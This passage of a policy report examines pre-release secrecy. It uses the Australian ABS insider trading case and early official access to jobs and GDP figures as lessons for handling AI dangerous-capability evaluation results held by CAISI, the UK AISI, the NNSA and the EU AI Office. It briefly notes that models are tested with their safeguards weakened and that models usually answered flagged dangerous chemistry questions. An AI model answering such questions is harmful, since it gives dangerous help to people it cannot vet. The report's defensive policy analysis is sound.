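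The friends planned to make about A$200,000, which the broadcaster SBS reported would have left each with about A$50,000 after tax. Kamay deliberately lost money on some trades to look like a normal trader. When the profits reached about A$195,000, he opened further accounts without telling Hill, and he went on to make about A$7 million. Hill received A$20,000, according to The New Daily's *NAB worker jailed for insider trading* (2015).

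Suspicious trading in derivatives prompted the investigation, according to *Two men sentenced in Australia’s largest insider trading case*, from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Police and ASIC began a joint investigation on 21 February 2014 and arrested both men on 9 May, about nine months after the trading started.

Both pleaded guilty. The CDPP's *Insider traders KAMAY and HILL* lists four counts of insider trading against Kamay, along with counts of dealing in identification information and in the proceeds of crime. Hill faced four counts of abuse of public office, one of insider trading and one of dealing in identification information. In March 2015 the Victorian Supreme Court sentenced Kamay to seven years and three months in prison and Hill to three years and three months. The government kept the profits. Kamay appealed against his sentence and lost in November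 2015.

The ABS had taken precautions. It had told a law reform inquiry, in a submission described in the ALRC's *Information and communication technology systems*, that its staff signed secrecy undertakings and could open only the sensitive databases they needed for their work. It also reviewed its access logs, which had set off no alert. Hill was relatively junior, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS staff member arrested for Criminal Code and Corporations Acts offences* (2014) confirms that he had "trusted access" to several economic collections before publication, so his activity would have looked like normal work in a log.

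Jonathan Palmer, the acting head of the ABS, told a Senate hearing that an insider can leak information without taking a document out of the building, according to SBS's *ABS controls fail to trigger insider alert*. The insider only has to pass on one total, or hint in some obscure way that the number will differ from what the market expects, much as Holmes did with his window blind.

A senator asked whether the ABS could lock its staff in between finishing the data and releasing it, as the government does with journalists on budget day. Palmer replied that this was impractical because staff sometimes finished reports days in advance. That is a good reason not to lock people up for days, but Palmer took the work schedule as fixed. NASS avoids the problem by leaving the final calculation until the last night, though this gives it less time to find mistakes.

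After the arrest, the ABS hired Belinda Gibson, a former deputy chair of the securities commission, to review its controls. She found no systemic problems and judged the controls broadly consistent with those of similar agencies. This is only limited reassurance, because Hill could probably have done the same thing at those agencies. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Independent review will help ABS maintain a strong information security culture* (2014) lists the four areas where she recommended improvements: access controls, culture and training, financial disclosures, and computer monitoring. By the time of the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Annual Report, 2014-15* (2015), the bureau had carried out all but three of her recommendations and expected to finish those by the end of 2015.

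It is hard to say how many of these reforms would have stopped Hill. Financial disclosures work best against staff who trade for themselves, but the profitable accounts belonged to Kamay. Tighter access might have helped more, because Hill would have had much less to pass on if he could see only one of the four kinds of data.

### How risk grows with the length of the list

Suppose that each person on an access list has a 0.1% chance of leaking any given release, and that each person's choice is independent of everyone else's. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 0.999. The chance that all *n* people keep it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

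1 − 0.999ⁿ

| People on the list | Risk for one release | Risk over 12 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 69.9% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 97.3% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate. The ABS had gone more than a century without an arrest for leaking statistics before Hill's, which could mean that nobody had leaked or that leakers had not been caught.

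The assumption of independence matters more than the exact percentage, because someone who leaks once will probably do it again. Suppose one person in 1,000 leaks every release and everyone else never leaks. With 20 people on the list, the risk for a single release is still 2.0%. If the same 20 people stay on the list all year, the chance of any leak that year is also 2.0%, instead of the 21.3% that independence implies. But when there is a leaker, all 12 releases get out, so the average number of leaks per year is 0.24 in both cases. If real leakers are more like this, as Holmes and Hill were, then catching the first leak quickly matters a lot, and rotating new people through the list is riskier than it looks.

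A valuable result also tempts everyone on the list at once. Suppose nine results in ten are dull, and each person has a 0.01% chance of leaking any one of them, while the tenth is sensational and the chance is 0.91%. The average is still 0.1%. The sensational result would leak about 94% of the time with 300 people on the list, and about 17% of the time with 20. A long list may therefore seem safe for years, until a sensational result comes along.

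The length of the list can also change people's behaviour. A leaker has more to fear as one of 20 suspects than as one of 300, and people may stop guarding a secret once they see that half the company knows it. Both effects make a long list riskier than the formula implies. A single technical mistake, such as a shared folder with the wrong settings, can also expose a result without anyone deciding to leak it.

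### Controls for an AI lab

An AI lab's position is closer to the ABS's than to NASS's, because its testing takes weeks and people outside the testing team need some of the results along the way. Locking up SecureBio's testers until launch would have kept the refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra secret, but it would also have left the problem unfixed at launch.

The most useful control is probably a short access list for each part of the result. Many people who work on an evaluation don't need to know its conclusion. An engineer repairing a safeguard needs the prompts that got past it, and staff who schedule computing time need to know only that a test is running. If 300 people handle some part of an evaluation but only 20 know the conclusion, the illustrative risk of the conclusion leaking falls from 25.9% to 2.0%. Each entry on the list should have a reason and an end date.

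The list has to include everyone who can open the files, whether or not they are supposed to. That means system administrators, executives' assistants, and anyone who could get the results from an AI tool that searches the company's documents.

A lab can adapt the practice of encrypting state estimates by storing biological and cyber results in different places, with different access lists, so that no single person has as much to sell as Hill did. It can also mix the new model's outputs with those of older models, under code names, so that graders can score them without knowing how the new model is doing, much as the clerks did not know which state's figures they were adding up.

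But some AI results are obvious to anyone watching the test. A tester who sees a model break into a simulated company network knows it succeeded before the final score is calculated. A single transcript may also contain a complete working attack, whereas one state's crop estimate is only part of the national estimate. Code names don't protect such a transcript, so the lab should encrypt it and restrict access to it from the moment the model produces it.

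Access logs are unlikely to reveal a leak by someone like Hill as it happens. They can reveal cruder behaviour, such as a person downloading thousands of transcripts or trying to open a folder they have no reason to use. If an outsider notices a suspicious bet, investigators can also use the logs to compare the time of the bet with when people opened the result. The logs need exact times for this comparison, and someone outside the testing team should keep them so that testers can't edit them.

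A lab can mark each reader's copy with small differences in wording or layout, which helps to trace a leak because a forwarded copy or screenshot points to the person who received it. The late revision in 1905 worked in a similar way by accident, since only someone with inside information could have known the earlier figures. A lab should not vary the scores, because a false number might spread as the real one. Anyone who compares two copies can find the marks, and rewriting the text removes them. Marking is therefore more useful for a long draft of a system card than for a judgement that someone can pass on in a few words.

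A trading ban should cover prediction markets as well as shares in the developer and in companies that its results could affect. It should also forbid passing information to others, since neither Holmes nor Hill needed to place the trades himself. The lab can't inspect the accounts of its employees' friends, so it depends partly on regulators and trading platforms to spot unusual bets. The lab should give them a named contact who can quickly check a suspicious trade against the access list.

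Under Hough's ruling, the case against Haas depended on a secrecy rule that the department had written down and that both men allegedly knew. A government safety institute should therefore put its own secrecy rule in writing and have each person acknowledge it before seeing a result. A private company's employees are not officials, so the company would normally rely on their employment contracts instead.

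A sealed room makes sense only for the final assembly, when a small group brings the scores together, agrees on the judgement and approves the text for publication. This might take a day, which is a reasonable time for people to go without their phones. The group could work as the crop board does, with each reviewer writing down a view before the discussion starts. Sealing the room will protect very little if everyone who enters already knows the answer, so it is worth doing only if the lab has kept the scores apart until then.

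The lab would also have to change two of the crop lockup's rules. First, it would need a supervised way to send urgent findings out of the room. Second, the chief executive would have to know the result before deciding whether to launch the model, whereas the Secretary of Agriculture can sign a report without knowing what it contains because the Secretary has nothing to decide. The reviewers can still record their judgement before the chief executive sees it, so that any later change can be detected.

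## Which officials should see economic figures early, and what the evidence shows

The Secretary of Agriculture learns the contents of a sensitive crop report only inside the lockup, and cannot leave until the report is public. The President can learn the monthly jobs figures the evening before their release, and can still phone people and post online. Britain used to let dozens of ministers and officials see its main economic figures a day early. It largely stopped doing so in 2017, which gave economists a rare chance to measure how early access had affected market prices.

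### How the jobs figures reach the White House

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the jobs report at 8:30 a.m., usually on a Friday. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3* (1985) requires the BLS to give the figures to the President as soon as they are available, through the chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA). In practice, White House economists get a confidential copy on Thursday afternoon and write a summary for the President, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*.

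The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) sends gross domestic product (GDP) figures to the President by the same route. Its director, Vipin Arora, explains in *Security and Release Procedures* (2025) that the figures go to the CEA chair only after BEA has approved them and prepared the final text for the public. By then, the White House could not influence the report without someone noticing.

Directive No. 3 is much stricter about everyone else. The head of the agency must set security conditions that prevent anyone from passing on or using the figures, and each recipient must know and agree to them. Nobody may have the figures for longer than an orderly review requires, and access under an embargo may begin no more than 30 minutes before the release. BEA gives Commerce Department policy officials at most 30 minutes' early access, in a secure setting. When BEA shares data under an embargo,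 it logs each recipient's name, the data and the time. BEA employees may not trade stocks, bonds or foreign currency once they know even one component of an unreleased indicator.

The President has the longest early access to the figures, under the fewest conditions. The directive makes executive branch employees who receive figures early responsible for preventing their release, but it sets no time limit for the President and doesn't require a secure room.

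The rule on comments is the only part of the directive that OMB has changed since 1985. In 2019 it asked whether to shorten or abolish the one-hour wait before officials could comment on a new figure. All 16 relevant responses favoured keeping some delay, and OMB dropped the idea until 2023, when it proposed a 30-minute wait. That change took effect on 19 February 2024. OMB says in the *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) that it shortened the wait to speed up communication, but that some delay is still necessary to separate the data from the government's interpretation. The 2024 version is still current, according to *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*.

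Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA under President Obama, thought the one-hour wait was pointless. He told Axios in *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) that analysts post detailed thoughts within minutes, so the government can hardly shape how people interpret the data. The rule also occasionally delayed Air Force One, because Obama had to wait before commenting on good jobs numbers. By contrast, COPAFS, an association of statistics users, argued in *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that the wait matters more now that politicians can use social media to bypass journalists and speak to the public directly.

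Furman is probably right about traders, who read the figures for themselves. But the 1971 dispute that led to the directive was about how the government described unemployment to the public, and many people may now first hear of a figure from a politician's post.

### A hint, a chart and a complaint

On the evening of 31 May 2018, Larry Kudlow, director of the White House National Economic Council, briefed President Trump on the next day's jobs report. At 7:21 a.m. on 1 June, Trump tweeted that he was "looking forward to seeing the employment numbers at 8:30 this morning". Treasury yields and the dollar rose within seconds, according to AP's *Trump’s teasing jobs report tweet raises questions* (2018). At 8:30, BLS announced that the economy had added 223,000 jobs in May, more than forecasters expected, and that unemployment had fallen to 3.8%.

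Kudlow defended the tweet by saying Trump "didn't give any numbers". But traders need only a hint that a number will differ from market expectations, as the Australian statistics chief told senators after the Hill case. Furman tweeted that if Trump had conveyed inside information, he should never get the briefing again. The AP noted that nothing requires a president to see the figures in advance. No stricter rule followed, and the proposal to relax the comment rule came ten months later.

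Trump's second disclosure contained actual figures. At 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026, he posted a chart of the change in private and government employment since January 2025. It included December's figures, which BLS did not publish until 8:30 the next morning. Bloomberg Government reported that the chart showed the private sector had added 654,000 jobs. This was a leak even if it was unintentional, since Trump had no authority to publish the figures early.

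A White House official told CBS News that the post was an "inadvertent public disclosure" of data partly derived from the advance figures, and that the White House was reviewing its protocols. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them."

One investment adviser saw no sign that traders had reacted. The chart gave running totals, while investors mainly want the monthly change and the unemployment rate. A trader could have subtracted the totals published a month earlier, but the chart also included revisions to previous months, so the result would have been only a rough estimate of December's change.

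A former BLS employee told The American Prospect anonymously that the acting head of BLS afterwards phoned the acting CEA chair and threatened to end the White House's early access if it happened again. They concluded that Trump had misunderstood because only the first page of the advance material carried an embargo label, and agreed to put one on every page. BLS did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so this account comes from one person.

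The threat was weaker than it sounds, because Directive No. 3 says that the agency "will provide" the figures to the President. To carry it out, BLS would probably have needed an exception from OMB, which is part of the White House. The label is also a limited remedy, because if aides make a chart from labelled pages, the chart won't have the label unless they add it.

About six weeks later, at 7:50 a.m. on 20 February, Trump posted that a government shutdown had "cost the U.S.A. at least two points in GDP". Mediaite's *‘The WORST!!!’ Trump Rages Over Disappointing Economic News* gives the time. Later that morning, BEA reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter of 2025, below the 3% analysts had expected. Reuters' *Trump nodded to low GDP numbers in social post* (2026) reported that trading in stock index futures picked up around the time of the post,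 but prices barely moved.

Trump may not have been drawing on the advance figures. BEA estimated that the shutdown had taken 1.15 points off growth, not two, and anyone could have guessed that it had done some damage. But traders had reason to read his complaint as a hint because he was entitled to see the report early. A president without early access could have posted the same words without revealing anything.

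### Why Britain ended most early access

Under a 2007 British law, ministers in the Cabinet Office and the devolved governments decide who may see official statistics before publication, according to the UK Statistics Authority. The main rules are in *The Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* (2008). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) generally allowed 24 hours' early access so that staff could brief ministers before they commented. One access list published by the ONS included two business ministers, a deputy director, a senior statistician and a special adviser, all with 24 hours' access.

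The lists of people with early access grew. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used freedom of information requests to find out how many people saw GDP early. There were 10 or 11 between 2006 and 2009, 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and about 50 by 2015. If each person had the 0.1% chance of leaking from the earlier illustration, the risk of a leak for a single release would have risen from about 1% to about 5%. More than 100 people had early access to some other figures.

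The UK Statistics Authority had been asking for a change to early access since 2010. In December 2016 John Pullinger, the head of ONS, told the authority's board that the growing number of people with access was damaging trust. As a compromise, he first cut the number of people and the length of access from 1 March 2017, but by June he had concluded that this wasn't working. In a letter, *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (2017), he announced that early access would stop on 1 July because the harm to public trust outweighed the benefit. He also cited a letter to *The Times* from 114 academics and other experts. According to Research Professional News (2017), there had also been reports of suspicious market movements before releases.

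The authority's chair, David Norgrove, welcomed the decision in his *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*. He argued on principle that ministers should not see statistics before Parliament and the public do, an objection that would apply even if nobody leaked a figure.

Pullinger's decision did not bind ministers in charge of other departments' statistics, and some disagreed with it. After a leak of a report on international students who overstayed their visas, Norgrove asked the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, to end early access. She replied in September 2017 that it was "essential", as Rutter reported in *Home Office considers limiting pre-release access after migration data leak* (2017). Her department would consider only a shorter list of recipients.

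The case for her view is that journalists ask ministers about a new figure immediately, and a minister who hasn't read it may say something wrong. That is a real problem, but ministers can wait to comment, as US officials must. Half an hour of silence does the public very little harm, whereas giving dozens of people access a day early creates a risk with every release.

Pullinger allowed exceptions as long as the Office for National Statistics (ONS) disclosed them. ONS publishes a list, and many of the exceptions involve the Bank of England. The Bank sometimes has to set interest rates shortly after new inflation or employment figures come out, and early access gives its officials more time to consider them. Other exceptions have covered weekly deaths in March 2020 and a winter survey of COVID-19 infections in 2023. The Treasury helps compile the public finance figures, so a few of its statistical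 staff kept their access while its ministers lost theirs, according to HM Treasury's *Public Sector Finances National Statistics* (2017).

Exceptions can also multiply. ONS lists eight for 2025 and two for 2018, although the 2018 count may be incomplete because ONS removes older documents from its site. Since each exception is public, anyone can at least see the trend and object.

### How to look for leaks in prices

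People who trade on a leaked figure push the price towards the level it will reach once the figure is public. Economists can therefore look for leaks without knowing who leaked, by checking whether prices tend to move in the same direction before a release as they do after it.

They first need to know which direction is right. Markets already reflect what forecasters expect, so a rise in retail sales may be bad news if everyone expected a bigger one. The useful measure is the surprise:

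surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past surprises

A surprise of +1 means the figure beat the forecast by a typical amount. Suppose four retail sales figures come out, and good news strengthens the pound. The table gives invented movements in the pound in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

| Release | Surprise | Move in the 90 minutes before | Move in the 5 minutes after |
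|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +9 | +11 |
| B | −1 | −10 | −14 |
| C | +1 | −2 | +22 |
| D | −1 | −11 | −5 |

The news was bad for B and D, so a fall was the right direction and their signs need reversing. The early moves then become 9, 10, −2 and 11, which average 7. The later moves average 13. On average, 7 of the pound's 20 points of movement, or 35%, came before the news was public. Economists call this early movement drift.

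If nobody knew anything in advance, the early moves would be wrong as often as right and would average about zero over many releases. Four releases are too few to rule out luck. The average of 7 has a standard error of about 3, so it is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the usual 5% test requires about 3.2 with four observations. If 60 releases had the same average and spread, the standard error would be about 0.8 and luck would be a very poor explanation.

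A suspicious price movement before a single release therefore proves little. According to The Edge Malaysia, Treasury futures rallied seconds before BLS published better-than-expected inflation data in December 2022, but BLS found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems. Checking for such movements can also miss disclosures. When BLS accidentally put inflation data online early in May 2024, prices didn't move sharply before the official release, apparently because few traders had noticed.

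The last half-hour before a release usually reveals the most about informed trading. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) gives two reasons for traders to wait until then. A trader who buys a day early risks losing money on unrelated news, and a trade is easier to hide when many other people are trading.

### What happened to the pound after 2017

Kurov and colleagues applied this test to ten regular British announcements from January 2012 to December 2019, using pound-dollar futures prices. Six of the ten reliably moved the pound. Four of these were ONS figures that officials saw a day early until July 2017: consumer prices, industrial production, retail sales and GDP. The other two were surveys of purchasing managers by a private company, IHS Markit. Officials did not see these in advance, so they served as a comparison group.

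Before July 2017, prices drifted ahead of three of the four ONS releases. The drift became statistically clear about 30 minutes before the release and made up 42% of the total price movement on average, ranging from 30% for industrial production to 50% for consumer prices. For example, a surprise of +1 in retail sales raised the pound by about 22 basis points, about 10 of them before the release. There was no drift before the two private surveys were released.

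After ONS ended early access, the drift in prices before release fell by about 94%, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. The reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%, which is consistent with the news now reaching everyone at once. Prices also took a few seconds longer to adjust.

Besides leaks, drift could come from traders who may be better at forecasting from public information, such as newspaper text, or from those who buy private data, such as satellite images, that hint at the official figure. But neither explains why the drift nearly vanished when ministers lost their access, since traders still had their forecasting models and satellite data.

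Something else could have changed in 2017. Kurov and colleagues looked for an earlier change in the drift, after the Brexit referendum in June 2016, and found none. A general change in the currency market is also unlikely, because the market's reaction to the two private surveys weakened after July 2017 while its reaction to the ONS figures grew. Sealed briefings for reporters continued, so they were probably not the source either.

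The evidence has gaps. The period after the change contains only about 30 releases of each figure, so Kurov and colleagues had to pool the announcements to get a clear answer. They could not identify anyone who leaked, and they describe their results as suggestive rather than conclusive. Puzzlingly, GDP showed no significant drift even though about 50 people saw it early, so a long access list evidently doesn't guarantee a leak.

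American evidence is mixed. In *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018), the same three economists and Georg Strasser found drift in stock index and Treasury futures before 9 of the 20 US announcements that moved those markets. The drift made up about 40% of the price movement. But when Kurov and colleagues later added 29 US announcements to their study of the pound, they found no significant drift before any of them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the markets and years were different. But they give less reason to blame the President's advisers than the British results give to blame someone on the ONS lists. A leak, perhaps through a friend or colleague of someone on a list, is still the most likely explanation for most of the British drift.

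### Which officials need an AI result early

The Bank of England kept some early access because it had a decision to make, while ministers who wanted to prepare a comment lost theirs. Early access to dangerous-capability results should likewise go only to officials who must act before publication, and should cover what they need to do so.

Before sharing a result early with anyone, the developer or safety institute can ask what that person would do with it that would be worse done after publication. A cyber-defence official could warn hospitals or arrange a software fix, so they need to know which weakness the model exploited, but not its score on a biology test. An official with the power to seek stronger safeguards or a later launch needs the judgement and the main evidence for it. A minister who plans to welcome the launch in a speech, and the minister's press officer, can read the system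 card when everyone else does.

A president or prime minister may have both roles. If a model can attack well-defended systems on its own, the head of government may have to decide how to respond, and officials shouldn't withhold the result because of what happened to the jobs figures. But they can limit what they hand over. If they explain the judgement and the decision required in a spoken briefing, there is no document to post. If the head of government needs a document, every page should carry the embargo label, and so should every chart or summary that staff make from it.

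The institute should publish each exception, as ONS does, with the recipient's job title and the reason for access. For an unannounced model, the list would reveal that a test had taken place, so the institute should publish the list with the result.

The rule that officials wait before commenting on newly published figures is also worth copying. Thirty minutes is enough to read a table of jobs figures, but not a system card with chapters on biology, cybersecurity and AI research. If politicians waited until the next day to comment, outside experts would have time to read the evidence first. Urgent safety instructions would have to be exempt.

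Developers and institutes cannot rely on the price test to judge whether their access lists are too long. AI results have no regular release date and no median forecast to measure a surprise against, and there are too few of them. Kurov and colleagues had 30 releases of each figure after the change and still had to pool several figures. A developer that published six system cards a year would take five years to reach 30. An institute would have to shorten its list without statistical proof of a leak, as Pullinger did, since Kurov and colleagues' study appeared five years after his decision.

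## How AI results reach governments before release

A single published directive governs which US officials may see the jobs figures early, but there is no equivalent for dangerous-capability results. In December 2026, a developer preparing a powerful model might give it to two federal agencies and a British institute, send a report to the EU and be required to send another to California, all under different deadlines and secrecy rules.

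Some of these bodies receive the developer's own results, and others receive the model and test it themselves. Officials who run their own tests produce new results, so the developer no longer controls the whole access list or decides alone when the hold ends.

| Channel | What officials receive | When | Secrecy rule | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | The model, often with weakened safeguards | Before and after launch | Terms of each agreement | Yes |
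| Executive Order 14409 (US) | The model, if it is strong enough at cyberattacks | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Nondisclosure terms and a classified benchmark | Officially |
| Energy Department nuclear tests (US) | The model | Before launch or after | Nuclear secrecy law | Yes |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | The model | Often before launch | Agreement with the developer | Yes |
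| AI Office (EU) | The developer's report on the model | By launch, or up to 15 working days later | Article 78 of the AI Act | The reporting code is, but the law behind it isn't |
| SB 53 (California) | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | About every three months; within 15 days | Exemption from public-records law | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Incident reports | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |

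### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI was originally the AI Safety Institute. It recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which signed in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

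According to NIST, developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, to give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Each arrangement brings in expertise that a small centre lacks but also adds people to the access list.

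The findings are supposed to help the developer make voluntary improvements, so the developer has to receive them while there is still time to use them. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations includes all those it has completed, whether or not they were published, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports.

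Some results still come out through a partner. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed a benchmark called DualChem with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. It has 600 secret questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, a subject the government chose.

Scale tested about 30 models and released its findings in October 2026. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous. A private company's benchmark report is useful, but it cannot replace the government's judgement of a particular unreleased model.

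CAISI is also moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

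Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect CAISI to gain influence and perhaps money, which it needs, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The crop reports suggest that experts can work close to politicians if they finish their judgement first. The Secretary of Agriculture signs a report but can't change it. Nobody has announced a similar protection for CAISI, which has no permanent director.

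### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

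A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, meaning one that meets the classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order describes the partners' role as promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

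The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, not at the public launch. If the government gets a model on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and the public on 14 April, some officials could know the result for 44 days before the launch. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, so officials could hold the result for even longer.

The order makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The details are in the framework, which the White House has not published. The order doesn't make clear whether the requirements also bind an official who has no access to the model but hears that it crossed the threshold. Knowing that would be enough to bet on the launch date.

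The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that the government should state openly which categories of capability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides. This seems right, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from reading that the test covers, say, finding unknown software flaws, but the test questions could be valuable to them.

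Another problem is that, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes using research centres under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, though, and the access period is only 30 days.

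The scheme also has gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the scheme applies to certain models whose developers don't release their code. If so, it misses open-weight models, whose flaws are the hardest to fix after release.

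### How voluntary the US review is

The order says it creates no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created one in practice.

His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

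These events don't prove that the review is compulsory. The export controls rested on a different legal power, and the framework wasn't finished until the end of July. CyberScoop reported that the controls followed threat intelligence from private companies, although that intelligence described abilities already available in older models. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But OpenAI agreed to a government request two weeks after seeing a rival lose its market overnight, which is weak evidence that it agreed freely.

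The distinction matters for the hold because a developer that can really refuse can bargain over who in government sees its results and what they may do with them. A developer that fears retaliation will probably accept whatever access list it is given. Publishing the terms would protect developers of every size, because they could refuse requests that went beyond those terms.

### Nuclear tests and results that are secret from the start

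Most results begin as ordinary confidential information, which the government may later classify. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is automatically "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. This applies regardless of who produced the information or whether they had seen secret documents.

Lawyers call information "born secret" if it is classified from the moment it is created. Under this doctrine, if a model worked out part of a nuclear weapon design from public physics papers, the transcript could be classified as soon as the model wrote it. The doctrine's reach is unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so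 no appeal court ruled on the question.

Developers therefore leave much of this testing to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff have the necessary clearances. Anthropic has partnered with NNSA since February 2024, according to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. NNSA tests the models for nuclear and radiological risks but gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

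The company that built the model therefore doesn't have full access to its own product's results. This protects well against leaks from the company, but it makes repairs harder, since engineers can't fix a failure that no one is allowed to describe to them. NNSA and Anthropic partly solved this problem by using the results to improve a safeguard without disclosing them. NNSA prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

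A similar approach might work for some biological results, but it wouldn't help the public judge whether a model is safe because, unlike a hold, classification has no fixed end date. For a nuclear result, a system card can usually report only that the test took place, who ran it and whether the developer acted on the advice.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

No British law requires developers to give AISI their models. They do so by agreement, and AISI, like CAISI, sends them its findings. Because AISI is part of a government department, anyone can ask for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Act has exemptions for information received in confidence, commercial interests and national security, so a request for an unreleased model's results would probably fail.

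AISI's findings reach the public mainly through its own reports, such as the one on the Zero Energy network, and through developers' system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. Developers publish the cards, but AISI can publish separately. Readers can then compare the two accounts, which makes it harder for a company to leave out an awkward finding.

In 2024, AISI and its US counterpart also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October launch, and published their report four weeks after the launch. It is less clear whether such cooperation could continue for covered frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the US framework stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

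AISI appears in the card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched a month after the framework was finished. This suggests that the framework contains no complete ban. A ban would hurt the US, because AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI and is still publishing, so it may be the best independent check available on some American models.

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the AI Office may know that a model exists well before anyone has tested it.

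Evaluation results arrive much later. Under the Code of Practice, which most leading developers signed in 2025, a company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains the company's tests, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim report without delay. A company that doesn't sign the voluntary code must show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies that break these rules.

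The AI Office may therefore see the results only on launch day. It can investigate afterwards, but it can't do much about a model already in use. The late deadline does keep the hold short within the EU, and an official who learns the judgement on launch day has little chance to trade on it.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the law, to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. These limits do not prevent officials from issuing warnings about a danger.

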